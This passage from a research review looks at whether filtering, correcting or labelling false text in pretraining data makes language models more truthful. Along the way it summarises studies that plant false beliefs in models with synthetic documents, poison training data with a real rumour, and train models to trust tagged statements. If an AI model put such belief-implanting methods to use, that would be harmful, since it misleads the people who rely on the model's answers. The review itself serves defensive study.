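| Ordinary assistant conversations | 0.89 |
| Mathematical problems | 0.75 |

The post attributes the loss of separation to the false facts. But the ordinary mathematical problems reduced the separation almost as much, so a change of subject could explain much of the effect. The test set also contained only 40 statements. The falsehoods spread little in the larger model, where training on the cake documents raised the probe score for the implanted claim from 0.09 to 0.47 but hardly changed the scores for related claims.

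### Deleting one false story

A developer who removes a falsehood wants to know what the model would have output without it. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) provides a comparison for one real story. During the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. The police had reported legal action against 183 people, only 24 of whom were charged with deliberately lighting fires.

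The researchers continued training a Qwen3.5 model on text that included 100 passages based on the false posts. These passages made up 1.76% of the text. Other versions of the model received corrected passages or neutral text in the same positions. The neutral version therefore approximates what a perfect filter would produce for this story, and the corrected version approximates what a perfect rewriter would produce.

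All three then wrote summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires. The researchers also asked for the number of people charged with deliberately lighting fires, and checked whether the answer was above 50 and whether it was above 100. The true number, 24, is below both limits:

| Training passages | Answers that claimed arson arrests | Wrong results on the two limits |
|---|---|---|
| False posts | 15 of 36 | 86 of 96 |
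| Neutral text | 1 of 36 | 68 of 96 |
| Corrected posts | 3 of 36 | 48 of 96 |

Leaving out the posts almost eliminated the story about arrests. Ten of the twelve prompts never mentioned arson, yet they produced 13 of the 15 false claims, so users could have been told the story without asking about it. This is good evidence that deleting a repeated falsehood can reduce false output.

In the last column, the model trained on neutral text often gave an inflated number even though it had never seen the posts, so deleting them isn't enough to teach a model the right one. Correcting the posts helped more, but the model trained on the corrected posts still failed half the time and never gave the exact figure of 24 at the end of training.

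The false wording mattered more than the false number, which was easier to check. In a separate test, Tian and Rizoiu varied the number and the wording of the training passages independently. When the passages said "arrests for arson", the model repeated that claim in 58.3% of its answers if the passages gave the correct number, 24, and in 66.7% if they gave the inflated one. When the passages described charges over deliberate fires, the model never claimed arson arrests, even if the number was wrong. A filter that compared only the number with the police report would therefore have kept passages that taught the false story.

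The story covers one subject, and each version of the model had only three training runs. In those runs, the false-post model claimed arson arrests in 5, 2 and 8 of its 12 answers, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. But neither comparison version did so more than once in any run.

Once a model has learned a falsehood, leaving it out of later training text may not remove it. Tian and Rizoiu tested this with models that had learned false capitals. After 2,048 further training updates on text that didn't mention the countries concerned, false answers rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. Training on true statements about the capitals did suppress the false answers.

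Even when correction fixed a model's direct answers, it didn't always repair tasks that depended on them. In one study, models were trained on text in which false statements about capitals had replaced the true ones. After correction, they favoured the true capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons. They were also tested on a game in which the model answered seven yes-or-no questions about which group of cities contained a country's capital, and a fixed rule used those answers to choose one of eight cities. The corrected models chose the right city in only 10.8% of games, slightly worse than chance. Models that had never learned the false capitals chose correctly in 88.4% of games after the same correction.

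The corrected models still chose correctly in 82.7% of games when the false statements had appeared beside the true ones, as they usually do on the web. The severe damage may therefore depend on a model losing access to the true version. That damage is still a reason to deal with known falsehoods before training, because a model corrected later can answer direct questions correctly and still fail elsewhere.

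### Filtering for accuracy in general

Removing a chosen story is much easier than filtering a corpus for accuracy. No known published experiment has filtered a real pretraining corpus for accuracy and then measured the model's truthfulness. The closest direct tests involve fine-tuning, where it is practical to check the text claim by claim.

In *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning*, the filter that checked the models' own writing against Wikipedia beat a random selection of claims by 6.7 to 19.8 percentage points. The gain was substantial, but the models' writing contained many errors. The average gain would probably be smaller on mostly accurate text, where a filter has less to remove.

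The gains are also harder to interpret because the internal filter improved accuracy even when the researchers applied it to the Wikipedia text itself. They assumed that this text was entirely correct, in which case the filter could remove only true claims. Accuracy still rose by between 5.8 and 30.4 points in all eight cases where enough text remained to train on. The likely reason is again that the filter removed facts that the model didn't already know.

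A filter can therefore make a model more accurate even when it removes no falsehoods. To separate the causes, an experiment would need to pretrain a model on each of several versions of the same corpus. The first version could leave out a set of repeated falsehoods, the second an equal amount of text with scattered errors, and the third an equal amount of true text on the same subjects. If repetition causes most of the errors, the first model should improve most on questions about popular misconceptions, such as those in TruthfulQA. The second should improve little when it always gives its most likely answer.

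### Finding the repeated falsehoods

If repeated falsehoods do the most damage, a developer could look for those and ignore most other errors. The easiest method, comparing pages and deleting whatever disagrees with the most common answer, would keep any falsehood that is repeated more often than the truth. In the corpus with 60 copies of Sydney, it would keep Sydney and delete Canberra. It would remove every error from the corpus with 40 copies of Canberra and 60 scattered errors, but the most likely answer there was already right. Krestnikov similarly warns that coordinated errors would evade filters that rely on diversity.

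Existing filters don't solve this problem. Churina and colleagues note that these filters target obvious patterns such as spam and toxicity, and weren't designed to catch plausible contradictions of established facts. A language model used as a judge could do better, but it may have learned the most repeated myths from the same kind of text, like the fallible judge that mistakes the ten-percent myth for fact.

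Filtering is most likely to work where a developer can check claims against a source that doesn't depend on how often the web repeats them. A list of capitals is enough to catch the claim that Sydney is Australia's capital, and established drug references could catch many dangerous claims about doses. Filtering works less well for stories like the one about the bushfires. "Police arrested 24 people for arson" has the right number and nearly the right meaning, so catching the error would require finding the police report and noticing the difference between an arrest for arson and a charge over a deliberately lit fire.

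A developer could also start from the model's mistakes and work back to the text. *PretrainRL* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) selects what to correct by searching for false answers to which a model already gives a high probability. A developer could use the same search to decide which claims to look for in the corpus. The laborious checking would then go to falsehoods that the model has learned, including those that make up only a tiny share of the text. But the search can identify false answers only if somebody already knows the right ones, so it works only for questions that people have settled.

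## What does removing text cost in capability?

Deleting text can make a model less capable, because a passage that contains a false claim may also contain true claims, vocabulary and reasoning worth learning. Nobody has published a measurement of this loss for a truth filter on a real pretraining corpus. The evidence comes mostly from filters that remove text for poor quality, toxicity or topic, and each result applies only partly to a truth filter. One difference is the amount removed. The imaginary judge that was right about 95% of claims removed about 7% of them, whereas several common filters for web text remove half of it or more.

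### Filters for quality and toxicity

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, pretrained 28 models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, on different selections from two public corpora. One of their filters scored web pages by how closely they resembled sources such as Wikipedia and books, and removed those with the worst scores. Another removed pages that an automatic tool rated as likely to be insulting, obscene or threatening. The researchers also ran both filters in reverse, removing the highest-quality pages or the least toxic ones. They then fine-tuned every model on the same question-answering tasks and compared it with a model pretrained on the whole corpus:

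| Pages removed | Text kept | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quality | 91% | +2.5% |
| Lowest quality, stricter | 73% | +1.2% |
| Lowest quality, strictest | 46% | +0.7% |
| Highest quality | 73% | −3.1% |
| Most toxic | 95% | −0.7% |
| Most toxic, stricter | 76% | −2.0% |
| Most toxic, strictest | 61% | −2.7% |
| Least toxic | 92% | +1.7% |

Removing low-quality pages improved performance, while removing toxic pages mostly hurt it. Longpre and colleagues note that the harm may come simply from having less text. But a quality filter that kept 73% of the corpus raised scores, and a toxicity filter that kept 76% lowered them, so the choice of text must matter too.

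Like the quality filter, a truth filter would favour the kinds of source that developers trust, so it might bring some of the same gain in capability. But the quality filter scores pages by how closely they resemble good writing, and a fluent hoax can score well. The gain from quality filtering therefore doesn't show that deleting false claims helps.

A truth filter, like the toxicity filter, removes examples of something a model may need to recognise. Removing the most toxic pages made models worse at identifying toxic text, and the models that identified it best had been trained without the least toxic pages. A model that has seen few false claims might similarly be worse at noticing one in a user's question. That would fit the earlier finding that some 4chan posts made a model easier to detoxify, though neither experiment involved falsehoods.

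Quality filtering also made models more likely to produce toxic text, even as it improved their answers. A developer who filters for truth would therefore have to measure truthfulness directly, because a model can score better on general tests while behaving worse in other ways.

### Books, and whether fiction helps

Longpre and colleagues also removed whole categories of text from the Pile, a corpus that combines 22 sources. Removing books did the most harm relative to their share of the text. They made up 7% of it, and removing them lowered the average score by 2.7%. Removing academic papers, which made up 13%, raised the average score by 0.2%. Even on academic questions, removing the papers did no harm, while removing Common Crawl lowered scores by 5.9%. The researchers hypothesize that the web pages and books covered much of the same academic material.

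This matters most for a truth filter that deletes every document containing a false sentence, since it would delete nearly all long books even if false sentences were only occasional.

The Pile experiment didn't separate novels from non-fiction, but a Norwegian one did. In *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models*, de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues (2024) gathered evidence for a scheme to compensate authors. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model without publishers' books and newspapers, then trained copies of it for 10,000 more steps on different collections of that material. The 28 test tasks included translation, summarisation, general knowledge and a Norwegian version of TruthfulQA. Books and newspapers together tended to improve the results, but the researchers report that adding fiction "seems to be detrimental".

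That is evidence that a predictor doesn't gain much from novels, even though a novel can teach it the streets of London. If most of the benefit of books comes from non-fiction, a filter that wrongly deletes novels would reduce capability less than the Pile result suggests.

However, the comparison was uneven, because the fiction collection had 5.3 billion words and the non-fiction collection had 12.4 billion. With the same number of training steps, the model would have gone through the fiction more than twice as often, and a model learns less from each repetition. The study also trained on novels alone at the end, whereas a developer would normally mix them in throughout. So the study gives a reason to doubt that fiction helps, but it doesn't show that deleting fiction from a mixed corpus would leave capability intact.

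### Does enough computing make filters unnecessary?

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) argue in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* that a sufficiently large model trained for long enough may perform best with no data filtering. The title refers to the computer scientist Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", that methods built on human judgement tend to lose to simpler ones that make better use of growing computing power.

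Their smallest experiment used a random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl. They compared the whole sample with what five filters left of it:

| Filter | What it removes | Text kept |
|---|---|---|
| Stop words | Pages with fewer than two occurrences of common English words such as "the" and "of" | 50.4% |
| Repetition | Pages that repeat too many lines or phrases | 45.3% |
| English | Pages that a classifier doesn't recognise as English | 28.2% |
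| RefinedWeb | Pages caught by the three filters above or by similar ones | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline | Duplicates and low-quality pages left by RefinedWeb | 2.1% |

The researchers trained models of different sizes for different lengths of time, often passing through the same text many times. They scored each model by its log loss on three other collections, including one of educational pages and one of synthetic text. A model with 15 million parameters did better with any of the first four filters than with the unfiltered sample, and further training seemed unlikely to change that. But models with 330 million parameters or more did better with the unfiltered sample than with any of the five filters, once they had trained long enough. The best result came from a model with one billion parameters trained on the unfiltered sample.

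DCLM-Baseline was at a disadvantage because 2.1% of the sample is only about 14 million tokens. But when the test was repeated with 100 million tokens of its output, a large enough model with enough training still did better on the unfiltered sample.

In one experiment, Mohri and colleagues also added junk text by taking extra web pages and shuffling the words in each. A model with 330 million parameters eventually did better with these pages than without them, except when the scrambled text was eight times the size of the original sample. Even then, they expect that longer training would have produced a gain. A scrambled page about France still has "Paris" and "France" near each other, so a model can learn from it that the two are connected.

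Larger samples need more training before unfiltered text outperforms RefinedWeb. A one-billion-parameter model needed about one pass through the 670 million tokens, three passes through two billion, and ten through ten billion. Larger models needed fewer passes. Mohri and colleagues extend these trends to estimate that unfiltered text would overtake RefinedWeb for a 240-trillion-token version of Common Crawl at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations (FLOP).

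The largest training runs that Mohri and colleagues cite used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, so the projected crossing, at 10³⁰, is about 2,000 times higher. They also cite a forecast that the largest runs will reach 10²⁹ by 2030. In one of the cases behind the projection, the model makes four passes through the text, and 10³⁰ operations would then mean about 170 trillion parameters, a thousand times as many as GPT-3. The projection also extrapolates 24,000-fold from results on at most ten billion tokens, and it covers only RefinedWeb. Mohri and colleagues expect filtering to stay important wherever computing power is the bottleneck.

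For a truth filter, the study mainly shows that discarding ordinary text reduces capability. All five filters removed about half of the sample or more, and none of them checked whether anything was true. A truth filter that removed 7% would give up far less. The study also measured log loss, which a model can lower by predicting myths as well as truths, so the result doesn't show that a model trained on unfiltered text is more truthful.

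### The exception for wrong answers

Mohri and colleagues expect some kinds of bad text to do harm. For example, they expect that a model of any size would learn the wrong capital if it were trained on enough copies of "The capital of France is Copenhagen".

Their explanation of why junk does so little harm also shows why falsehoods differ. They analyse a simple linear network that has to learn several unrelated tasks, where the input always reveals which task it belongs to. If the network has enough capacity, it can handle each task separately and loses nothing by learning the useless ones too. Scrambled pages fit this model because a few words are enough to reveal the scrambling. But a page that names the wrong capital can read exactly like a page that names the right one until the city appears. A large network can treat the two pages differently before that point only if something earlier,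 such as the source or a previous falsehood, distinguishes them.

They also derive a condition for when a filter helps. Their idealised model answers a question by looking at similar training passages, giving each answer a probability equal to its share of them. Let p be the share with the right answer. Let r be the fraction of wrong passages that the filter keeps, divided by the fraction of right passages that it keeps. The filter then lowers the loss on the right answer by

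−log[p + (1 − p)·r]

This is positive only if r is below 1, so the filter helps only if it keeps a larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones among the passages that bear on the question.

The earlier filter removed 90% of the false copies from the brain corpus and 10% of the true ones, so r is 0.1/0.9, or 0.11. With p at 0.3, the loss falls by 0.97. If 95% of the passages had been right to begin with, the same filter would raise the probability of the right answer only from 95% to 99.4%, and the loss would fall by 0.05. A very strict filter can do harm. If it keeps 2% of the wrong passages and 1% of the right ones, it removes nearly every falsehood but lowers the probability of the right answer from 95% to about 90%.

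How often is Common Crawl wrong, then? To get a rough idea, Mohri and colleagues took questions in four subjects from *MMLU*, a large multiple-choice exam for language models, and searched for pages with matching keywords. A small version of GPT-5 judged whether each page supported the correct answer, refuted it or did neither:

| Subject | Average number supporting | Average number refuting |
|---|---|---|
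| World religions | 5.89 | 0.00 |
| Astronomy | 2.03 | 0.14 |
| College biology | 2.67 | 0.17 |
| Medical genetics | 2.80 | 0.23 |

Supporting pages outnumbered refuting ones by at least twelve to one. By the formula, a truth filter would help little on such questions and could easily do harm by deleting sound pages.

But the count is small, and it covers subjects where a filter would remove the least. The researchers chose subjects with very rare keywords so that a search would find the right pages, and few people spread rumours about medical genetics. TruthfulQA's questions cover misconceptions that people do spread, and a count for those questions might look more like the brain corpus. It therefore makes sense for a developer to leave most subjects unfiltered and look for the few where wrong answers are common.

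### Cutting out a topic

Two groups have removed information about weapons from pretraining text with little damage to the rest of what a model knows. Their results are the best evidence that careful deletion can do little harm to capability.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, aiming for models that knew little of the biology relevant to biological weapons. They used 550 billion tokens, the last 50 billion from a more selective mixture. They tested what the models knew with questions on related knowledge that is harmless in itself.

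The strong filter deleted every document containing at least two terms from a list of about 6,000. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the main part of training and 9.36% in the last part. A weaker version used a classifier to check the flagged documents in the last part, and removed only 4.96% of that part's documents. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

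The filtered models did no better than guessing on a version of the weapons test that didn't show the answer options. They showed no apparent overall loss on general tests, but EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, the researchers' plain-language summary, mentions small losses on MMLU with the strong filter. The filtered models could still use the missing information if it appeared in the prompt. A model trained with a truth filter could likewise repeat a falsehood that it found in a search result.

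The AI company Anthropic ran a similar experiment on information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) report that accuracy on the target test fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the model's advantage over guessing shrank from 8.7 points to 5.8, which is the 33% relative drop they report. At the same filter setting, scores on code, prose and general knowledge didn't fall significantly. Stricter filtering mainly threatened performance in ordinary chemistry and biology.

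Neither experiment tests the effect of having less text. Chen and colleagues topped up the filtered corpus until it had as many examples as the original, and O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on the same number of tokens as the unfiltered one. A developer with plenty of spare text can also replace what a truth filter removes, at least on subjects people write about often.

Chen and colleagues also found that a classifier that does better on a test can make a worse filter. Their most accurate classifier on test documents written by a language model was a large model given written instructions. But when they used it to recheck pages that a smaller classifier had flagged, the combined filter slightly raised the score on weapons questions instead of lowering it. They suspect that real web pages differed too much from the test documents. A developer who chooses a truth classifier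 by its score on a benchmark of claims also risks getting a worse filter.

### Why is a topic easier to remove than falsehood?

A topic usually has its own vocabulary, so a simple word list can find pages about it. A page about making a pathogen more infectious, for example, has to use technical terms. But a false claim and its correction can share nearly all their words. A list that catches "Humans use ten percent of their brains" will also catch "Humans don't use only ten percent of their brains."

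Mistaken deletions also do less harm when the filter targets a topic. In the last part of O'Brien and colleagues' training text, the classifier approved about 47% of the documents the word list had flagged. The strong filter deleted these too, yet the model lost little capability. Most of the wrongly deleted pages presumably dealt with neighbouring parts of biology that other pages also covered. A truth filter makes its mistakes on the same questions whose answers it is supposed to correct. If it deletes the corrections of a myth together with the myth, r in the formula rises towards 1 and the benefit disappears.

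Weapons filters and truth filters differ even more in what counts as success. A weapons filter succeeds if the model can only guess at the answers. A truth filter that deleted every page about brains would also leave the model guessing, but that would be a failure, because base models tend to state something plausible when they lack a fact. The developer needs a model that answers correctly, so the filter has to separate true pages from false ones within every subject.

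O'Brien and colleagues offer a more general explanation for why filtering works on weapons knowledge but has worked poorly on toxicity. They speculate that it suits precise knowledge found in a small set of documents, but not *propensities*, such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests, which require no precise knowledge. Falsehood can involve either. A particular rumour, such as the one about arson arrests in Australia, is precise and comes from identifiable posts, so deleting those posts can work. Confidently answering questions about unfamiliar people is a propensity, and a model can pick it up from any biography.

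### Deleting the sentences that state a fact

*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) comes close to testing whether a model still learns a fact when a truth filter wrongly deletes the sentences that state it. The experiment's purpose was to check methods for tracing a model's output back to its training text, which required pairs of models trained with and without the text that supports certain facts.

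The researchers used small GPT-2-type models, one trained on 5.6 billion tokens of openly licensed text and another on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia. Each fact linked two names, such as Warsaw and Poland, and counted as learned only if the model ranked the right answer first for all three wordings of the question. For every learned fact whose names appeared together at least ten times, the researchers deleted each sentence that contained both names. They also deleted sentences with only one of the names, unless that name was very common. They then trained a new model on the remaining text.

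Among facts with enough support in the corpus, accuracy fell by only 3.7 points on the open text and 3.2 points on Wikipedia. The models didn't know much to begin with, so these are larger losses than they seem:

| | Open text | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Facts with enough support | 601 | 3,221 |
| Accuracy before deletion | 18.8% | 20.5% |
| Accuracy after deletion | 15.1% | 17.3% |
| Share of accuracy lost | about a fifth | about a sixth |
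| Learned facts that the second model lacked | 52 | 261 |

The last row is more informative than the averages. With an accuracy of 18.8% on 601 facts, the first model got about 113 right. The second got 52 of those wrong, or 46%, but got about 30 others right that the first had got wrong. On Wikipedia, the loss was about 40% of the learned facts. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the gains to reduced competition between answers. With most mentions of Warsaw gone, for instance, the model could answer Prague instead of Warsaw for the capital of the Czech Republic.

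So more than half of the learned facts survived the deletion of the sentences that stated them. Some may have survived because the search missed unusual spellings, and others because a model can predict a person's country from a surname. Each model was trained only once, so chance accounts for some of the changes in both directions.

This partly helps a truth filter, because a model can sometimes still learn a fact after the filter wrongly deletes the sentences that state it. But a model should also be able to learn a falsehood that no remaining sentence states, as in the earlier case of a model that names Sydney as Australia's capital without having read that anywhere. When the researchers traced the Wikipedia model's correct answers to the ten training sentences that seemed to matter most, 66% of these sentences mentioned only one of the two names and 19% mentioned both. The tracing methods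 are unreliable, but their results support the experiment's finding that much of what a model learns about a fact comes from text that doesn't state it.

### Losses that an average hides

A small average loss of capability can hide a large loss for particular people or subjects. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, applied seven filters to samples of Common Crawl from August 2024 and counted which people's names disappeared. They trained no models, so their figures describe the text removed, not the effect on a model's abilities.

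Filters with the same stated purpose removed different things. One word list mostly caught pornography, while another's most frequent matches included "slave" and "married to", which also appear in histories and biographies. One toxicity classifier flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that another flagged. The filters also affected some groups more than others. The list aimed at pornography removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of the mentions of Western men. For every word list and toxicity classifier, the group that lost the largest share of its mentions was a group of women.

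Quality filters removed far more text, between 11% and 45% of the mentions, but they were poor at finding harmful sentences. One that favoured pages resembling Wikipedia left in more than 90% of the sentences that the other filters had flagged. Quality filters may also miss falsehoods, since many appear in well-written text.

Two truth judges with equal accuracy could differ just as much in what they delete. The losses would probably be heaviest on disputed subjects, such as vaccines, diets and elections, where a judge finds more false claims and also mislabels more rebuttals as false, as GPT-4 did with vaccines. General tests of reading, code and common sense would hardly show these losses, so a developer would have to test the model trained on the filtered text on the disputed subjects.

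## Does labelling false text work better than deleting it?

A developer who finds a false passage can keep it and label it, for example as unreliable or with the name of the website it came from. In 2021, Evans and colleagues suggested annotating doubtful text. Researchers have since tried several kinds of label, though mostly for purposes other than truthfulness.

In the corpus with 70 copies of the ten-percent myth and 30 of the truth, the filter catches 90% of the false copies and wrongly catches 10% of the true ones. Suppose it now puts "unreliable" before the sentences it would have deleted and "reliable" before the rest. "Reliable" then precedes 7 copies of the myth and 27 of the truth, so the best predictor gives the myth a probability of 21% after that word, the same as after deletion, and 95% after "unreliable". In general, a perfect predictor makes the same predictions after "reliable"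 as it would if all the text labelled "unreliable" had been deleted.

Any advantage of labels must therefore come from what else a model learns from the text. It can still learn vocabulary, reasoning and true facts from a page with one false claim. The judge's mistakes also do less harm when text is labelled rather than deleted. If a developer in 1984 had labelled Marshall and Warren's suggestion about ulcers as unreliable, the model would still have been trained on it.

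However, the myth's probability is 21% only when the prompt contains the word "reliable". Without a label, a model that averages over both kinds of text gives the myth a probability of 70% again. A real network also may not keep the two kinds of text apart.

### Web addresses as labels

A document's web address is the easiest label to add, because crawlers already record it and nobody has to judge the content. Researchers call such information about a document *metadata*, and they call training on text that follows it *metadata conditioning*. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) placed the site's name, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each document for the first 90% of pretraining. They computed the loss only on the document's text. For the last 10%, which they call the cooldown, they trained on documents without site names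 so that the model would also work without them.

They compared a model with 1.6 billion parameters trained in this way with three others of the same size. One had ordinary training on the same amount of text, one trained on the best 70% of a larger pool according to a quality classifier, and one trained on half as much text again:

| Training | Tokens | Average of ten tests | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
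| Ordinary | 160 billion | 55.7 | 35.2 |
| Text selected for quality | 160 billion | 56.0 | 37.8 |
| Ordinary, more text | 240 billion | 56.7 | 37.8 |
| Addresses, then cooldown | 160 billion | 56.7 | 38.5 |

Training with addresses gave the same average score as training on 50% more text. It also did slightly better than selection, but that comparison is unfair to deletion, because the same classifier had already been used to select the corpus, so a second round had less left to improve. The 3.3-point gain on TruthfulQA is encouraging, but each model was trained only once, and the two models without addresses that did better than the ordinary one gained almost as much.

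When using the model, a developer can put a web address before the question. Without one, the model scored 54.7% on a test of common sense. A trivia site's address raised the score to 60.9%, and 4chan's lowered it to 53.6%. Invented addresses such as factquizmaster.com also improved scores on several tests, and Wikipedia's address made the model's writing less toxic.

The addresses don't have to be meaningful during training. When Gao and colleagues replaced each one with a random string, the average stayed at 56.7. They conclude that the benefit comes from grouping documents by source or topic. A model can therefore learn what each group is like from the text itself, without a developer ranking the sources first. But nothing in this procedure favours groups of true documents over groups of false ones, and a network of sites that repeat the same hoax also forms a group.

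The cooldown matters because a model that saw addresses throughout training averaged only 50.3 when tested without them, well below ordinary training. But it creates a difficulty for truth labels, because unlabelled text in the last tenth of training would contain the myths at their usual frequency, without any warning. A developer would probably want to filter the cooldown text, which is a much smaller job than filtering the whole corpus.

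### Labels for quality

In *Introspective X Training*, Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026) used labels that require a judgement about each document. A language model scored documents on writing style, expertise, educational value, efficiency, and the density and accuracy of their facts. It then gave each document an overall grade from "low" to "high" and wrote a short critique. During training, the researchers placed either the grade or the critique before the document. When they used the trained model, they put a description of the quality they wanted before the prompt.

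The researchers trained a model with 7.5 billion parameters from scratch, with grades on only the mathematics and code. Its average score was 48.7, compared with 43.1 for ordinary training, and most of the gain was in those two subjects. In other experiments, they continued training an existing model, and the labelled version needed up to 2.8 times less computing to reach the same score, even including the computing used for grading. But when the researchers left the grade out of the prompt, the advantage nearly disappeared.

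Cui and colleagues also compared labelling with filtering, and found that keeping low-quality text with its grade worked better than removing it. This is the most direct evidence in favour of labels, but the grades measured quality, and accuracy was only part of one of the five scores. Badly written text still contains useful code and correct sums, so training on it can help a model. A fluent hoax can also score well, as it can with quality filters.

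Labels can also make a model worse at inferring what kind of text it is reading when no label is present. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) tested this on text generated from artificial grammars. Models trained with labels did worse than models trained without them when a prompt was too short to reveal which grammar had produced it, and better when the prompt was longer. People's questions are often short. For example, "How much of our brains do we use?" contains few clues about whether the answer should resemble a textbook or an advertisement.

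Perfect truth labels could remove a predictor's incentive to check statements, as perfect filtering does. If every one of Ravfogel and colleagues' four-word texts began with a correct label, a predictor would gain nothing by checking the first statement.

Placing the verdict after the claim would avoid this. The predictor would then have to predict the word "false" from the preceding text, and pretraining would reward it for judging correctly. But a verdict after the claim, like a refutation, can't lower the probability of the false sentence before it. A developer could put the source before the claim and the verdict after it, though none of these experiments did so.

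### Can a model learn which sources to trust?

The labels discussed so far change what a model writes when a prompt contains them. Labels could also change how much the model learns from a document. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, found a large effect of this kind in small models trained on invented biographies. One eighth of the training text described people whose biographies each appeared 100 times. The rest was "junk" biographies of people drawn from a separate pool of 100 million, most of whom never appeared.

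Adding the junk to the useful biographies cut the amount of useful information that a model stored by a factor of about 20. When the researchers put a special token before every useful biography, the junk cut that amount by only a factor of two. With 300 appearances per biography instead of 100, the token eliminated the loss. Allen-Zhu and Li compare the token to the name "wikipedia.org" at the start of a Wikipedia paragraph, and suggest that a model could learn by itself which sites are rich in knowledge.

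But the junk consisted of facts that appeared too rarely to learn, not falsehoods, so the model learned to favour text that would come up again. When the researchers made the junk highly repetitive, by drawing it from only 1,000 people, the model stored useful facts just as well, even without a token. Popular myths are also repeated often, so a model could learn by the same process that a site full of them is worth remembering.

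Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, came closer to truth. They gave famous people random aliases and fine-tuned Pythia, with 2.8 billion parameters, in two stages:

1. The model read definitions such as "xyz is Cleopatra", each with one of two random strings in front as a tag. It also read questions and answers about the aliases. With the first tag, the answers agreed with the definition, so that xyz had been a queen. With the second, the answers fitted somebody else.
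2. The model read new definitions with the same two tags, but no questions about the new aliases.

When the researchers then asked about the new aliases, the model answered better if the definition had carried the reliable tag. Nothing in the second stage's training text showed which new definitions were right, so the model must have learned in the first stage to take more from one source than from the other. The effect was small but consistent over 20 repetitions, and was stronger in larger models.

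A trusted source can also mislead a model. In a further experiment, Krasheninnikov and colleagues made 5% of the definitions with the reliable tag false and 5% of those with the unreliable tag true. The model learned more from the false definitions with the reliable tag than from the true definitions with the unreliable one. By analogy, a model might learn an encyclopedia's rare mistake more readily than a correct forum post. The researchers warn that conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings could gain trust in the same way, because so much other text supports them.

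It is also unclear how far the learned trust extends. When a question asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model answered better from definitions with an entirely new tag than from those with the reliable tag, and the researchers couldn't explain why. They used only toy data, and the effect appeared only when the famous person's name came last in the definition.

The model probably didn't store each definition with a note about its source. The researchers trained probes on its internal activity while it answered questions, and with the usual word order the probes couldn't detect which tag a definition had carried. The tag seems to have influenced how strongly the model learned the definition and then to have been lost. If so, such a model could learn more strongly from some sites than from others and still be unable to identify where it had learned a claim.

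Labels can also increase a model's trust in falsehoods. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), researchers trained models to accept statements inside a tag reserved for facts. Training reduced the signs of falsity in the models' internal activity when they read false statements, and almost eliminated those signs when the statements were inside the tag. A developer who teaches a model to trust a label therefore has to control who can apply it.

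### Do models learn that a document is false?

The most explicit label is a warning at the top of a document that its contents are untrue. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested such warnings while studying how to give models false beliefs. In the main experiments, a language model wrote news articles, textbook passages and academic papers set in a world where an invented claim was true. The researchers then fine-tuned a different model, a 70-billion-parameter assistant version of Llama 3.3, on 40,000 of these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages.

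They chose 24 false claims of four kinds:

| Kind of claim | Example |
|---|---|
| Event after the model's training text ended | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 |
| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson refused to join LIV Golf in 2022 |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Obvious error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

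Models trained on the false claims without warnings usually adopted them. They used the claims when writing code or making estimates, and defended them in a debate with another model. They mostly kept to the claims even when the researchers told them that the training had included something false and asked for an answer from first principles. They were less firm about claims that contradicted basic knowledge.

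Warnings at the top of the documents lowered belief in the obvious errors but had little or no effect on belief in the more plausible claims. This is a serious problem for labelling, because warnings matter most for plausible falsehoods. Telling the model to pretend that a claim was true prevented belief in it, but only when the training examples were conversations with an assistant.

Log loss may explain this. A warning takes up one line, but learning the claim makes hundreds of later tokens easier to predict. A perfect predictor could use the claim only in documents that open with a warning. But if every document about Roman concrete and methane opens with a warning, the corpus doesn't determine what the model should say about the subject when there is no warning, just as no text determined how to continue the prompt about the elves. The original pretraining text had already settled what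 to say about gravity. This would explain why warnings worked better against obvious errors, although the results don't prove it.

Another part of the study also suggests that labelling a false claim does little to stop a model from accepting it. Slocum and colleagues found that the models mentioned the false claims in unrelated conversations, so they put a meaningless tag at the start of every training document and excluded the tag from the loss. The models then brought up the claims less often, but they still gave the false answer when asked about the subject without the tag.

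Models handle the same information much better when it is in the prompt. Slocum and colleagues gave an untrained copy of the model a description of a false world and told it to pretend the description was true. It answered as if it were true, but largely stopped pretending when told to scrutinise its answers. The difficulty therefore seems to be carrying the warning over from training to a later conversation that doesn't repeat it.

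Krasheninnikov and colleagues saw a similar weakness in a side experiment that used "is" and "is not" instead of random tags. After training on sentences such as "xyz is Cleopatra" and "abc is not Socrates", the model was better at naming the person behind an alias when the sentence had used "is". But "is" gave no advantage on questions about that person's attributes, such as the country where they had lived.

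These results are relevant to fact-checks, which a filter for false assertions would keep. But unlike a warning placed over a false article, a good fact-check also gives the right answer, as the corrected passages did in the bushfire experiment. Half of the documents in the main experiments also promoted a single claim, so a warning might work better on a false page among many accurate ones.

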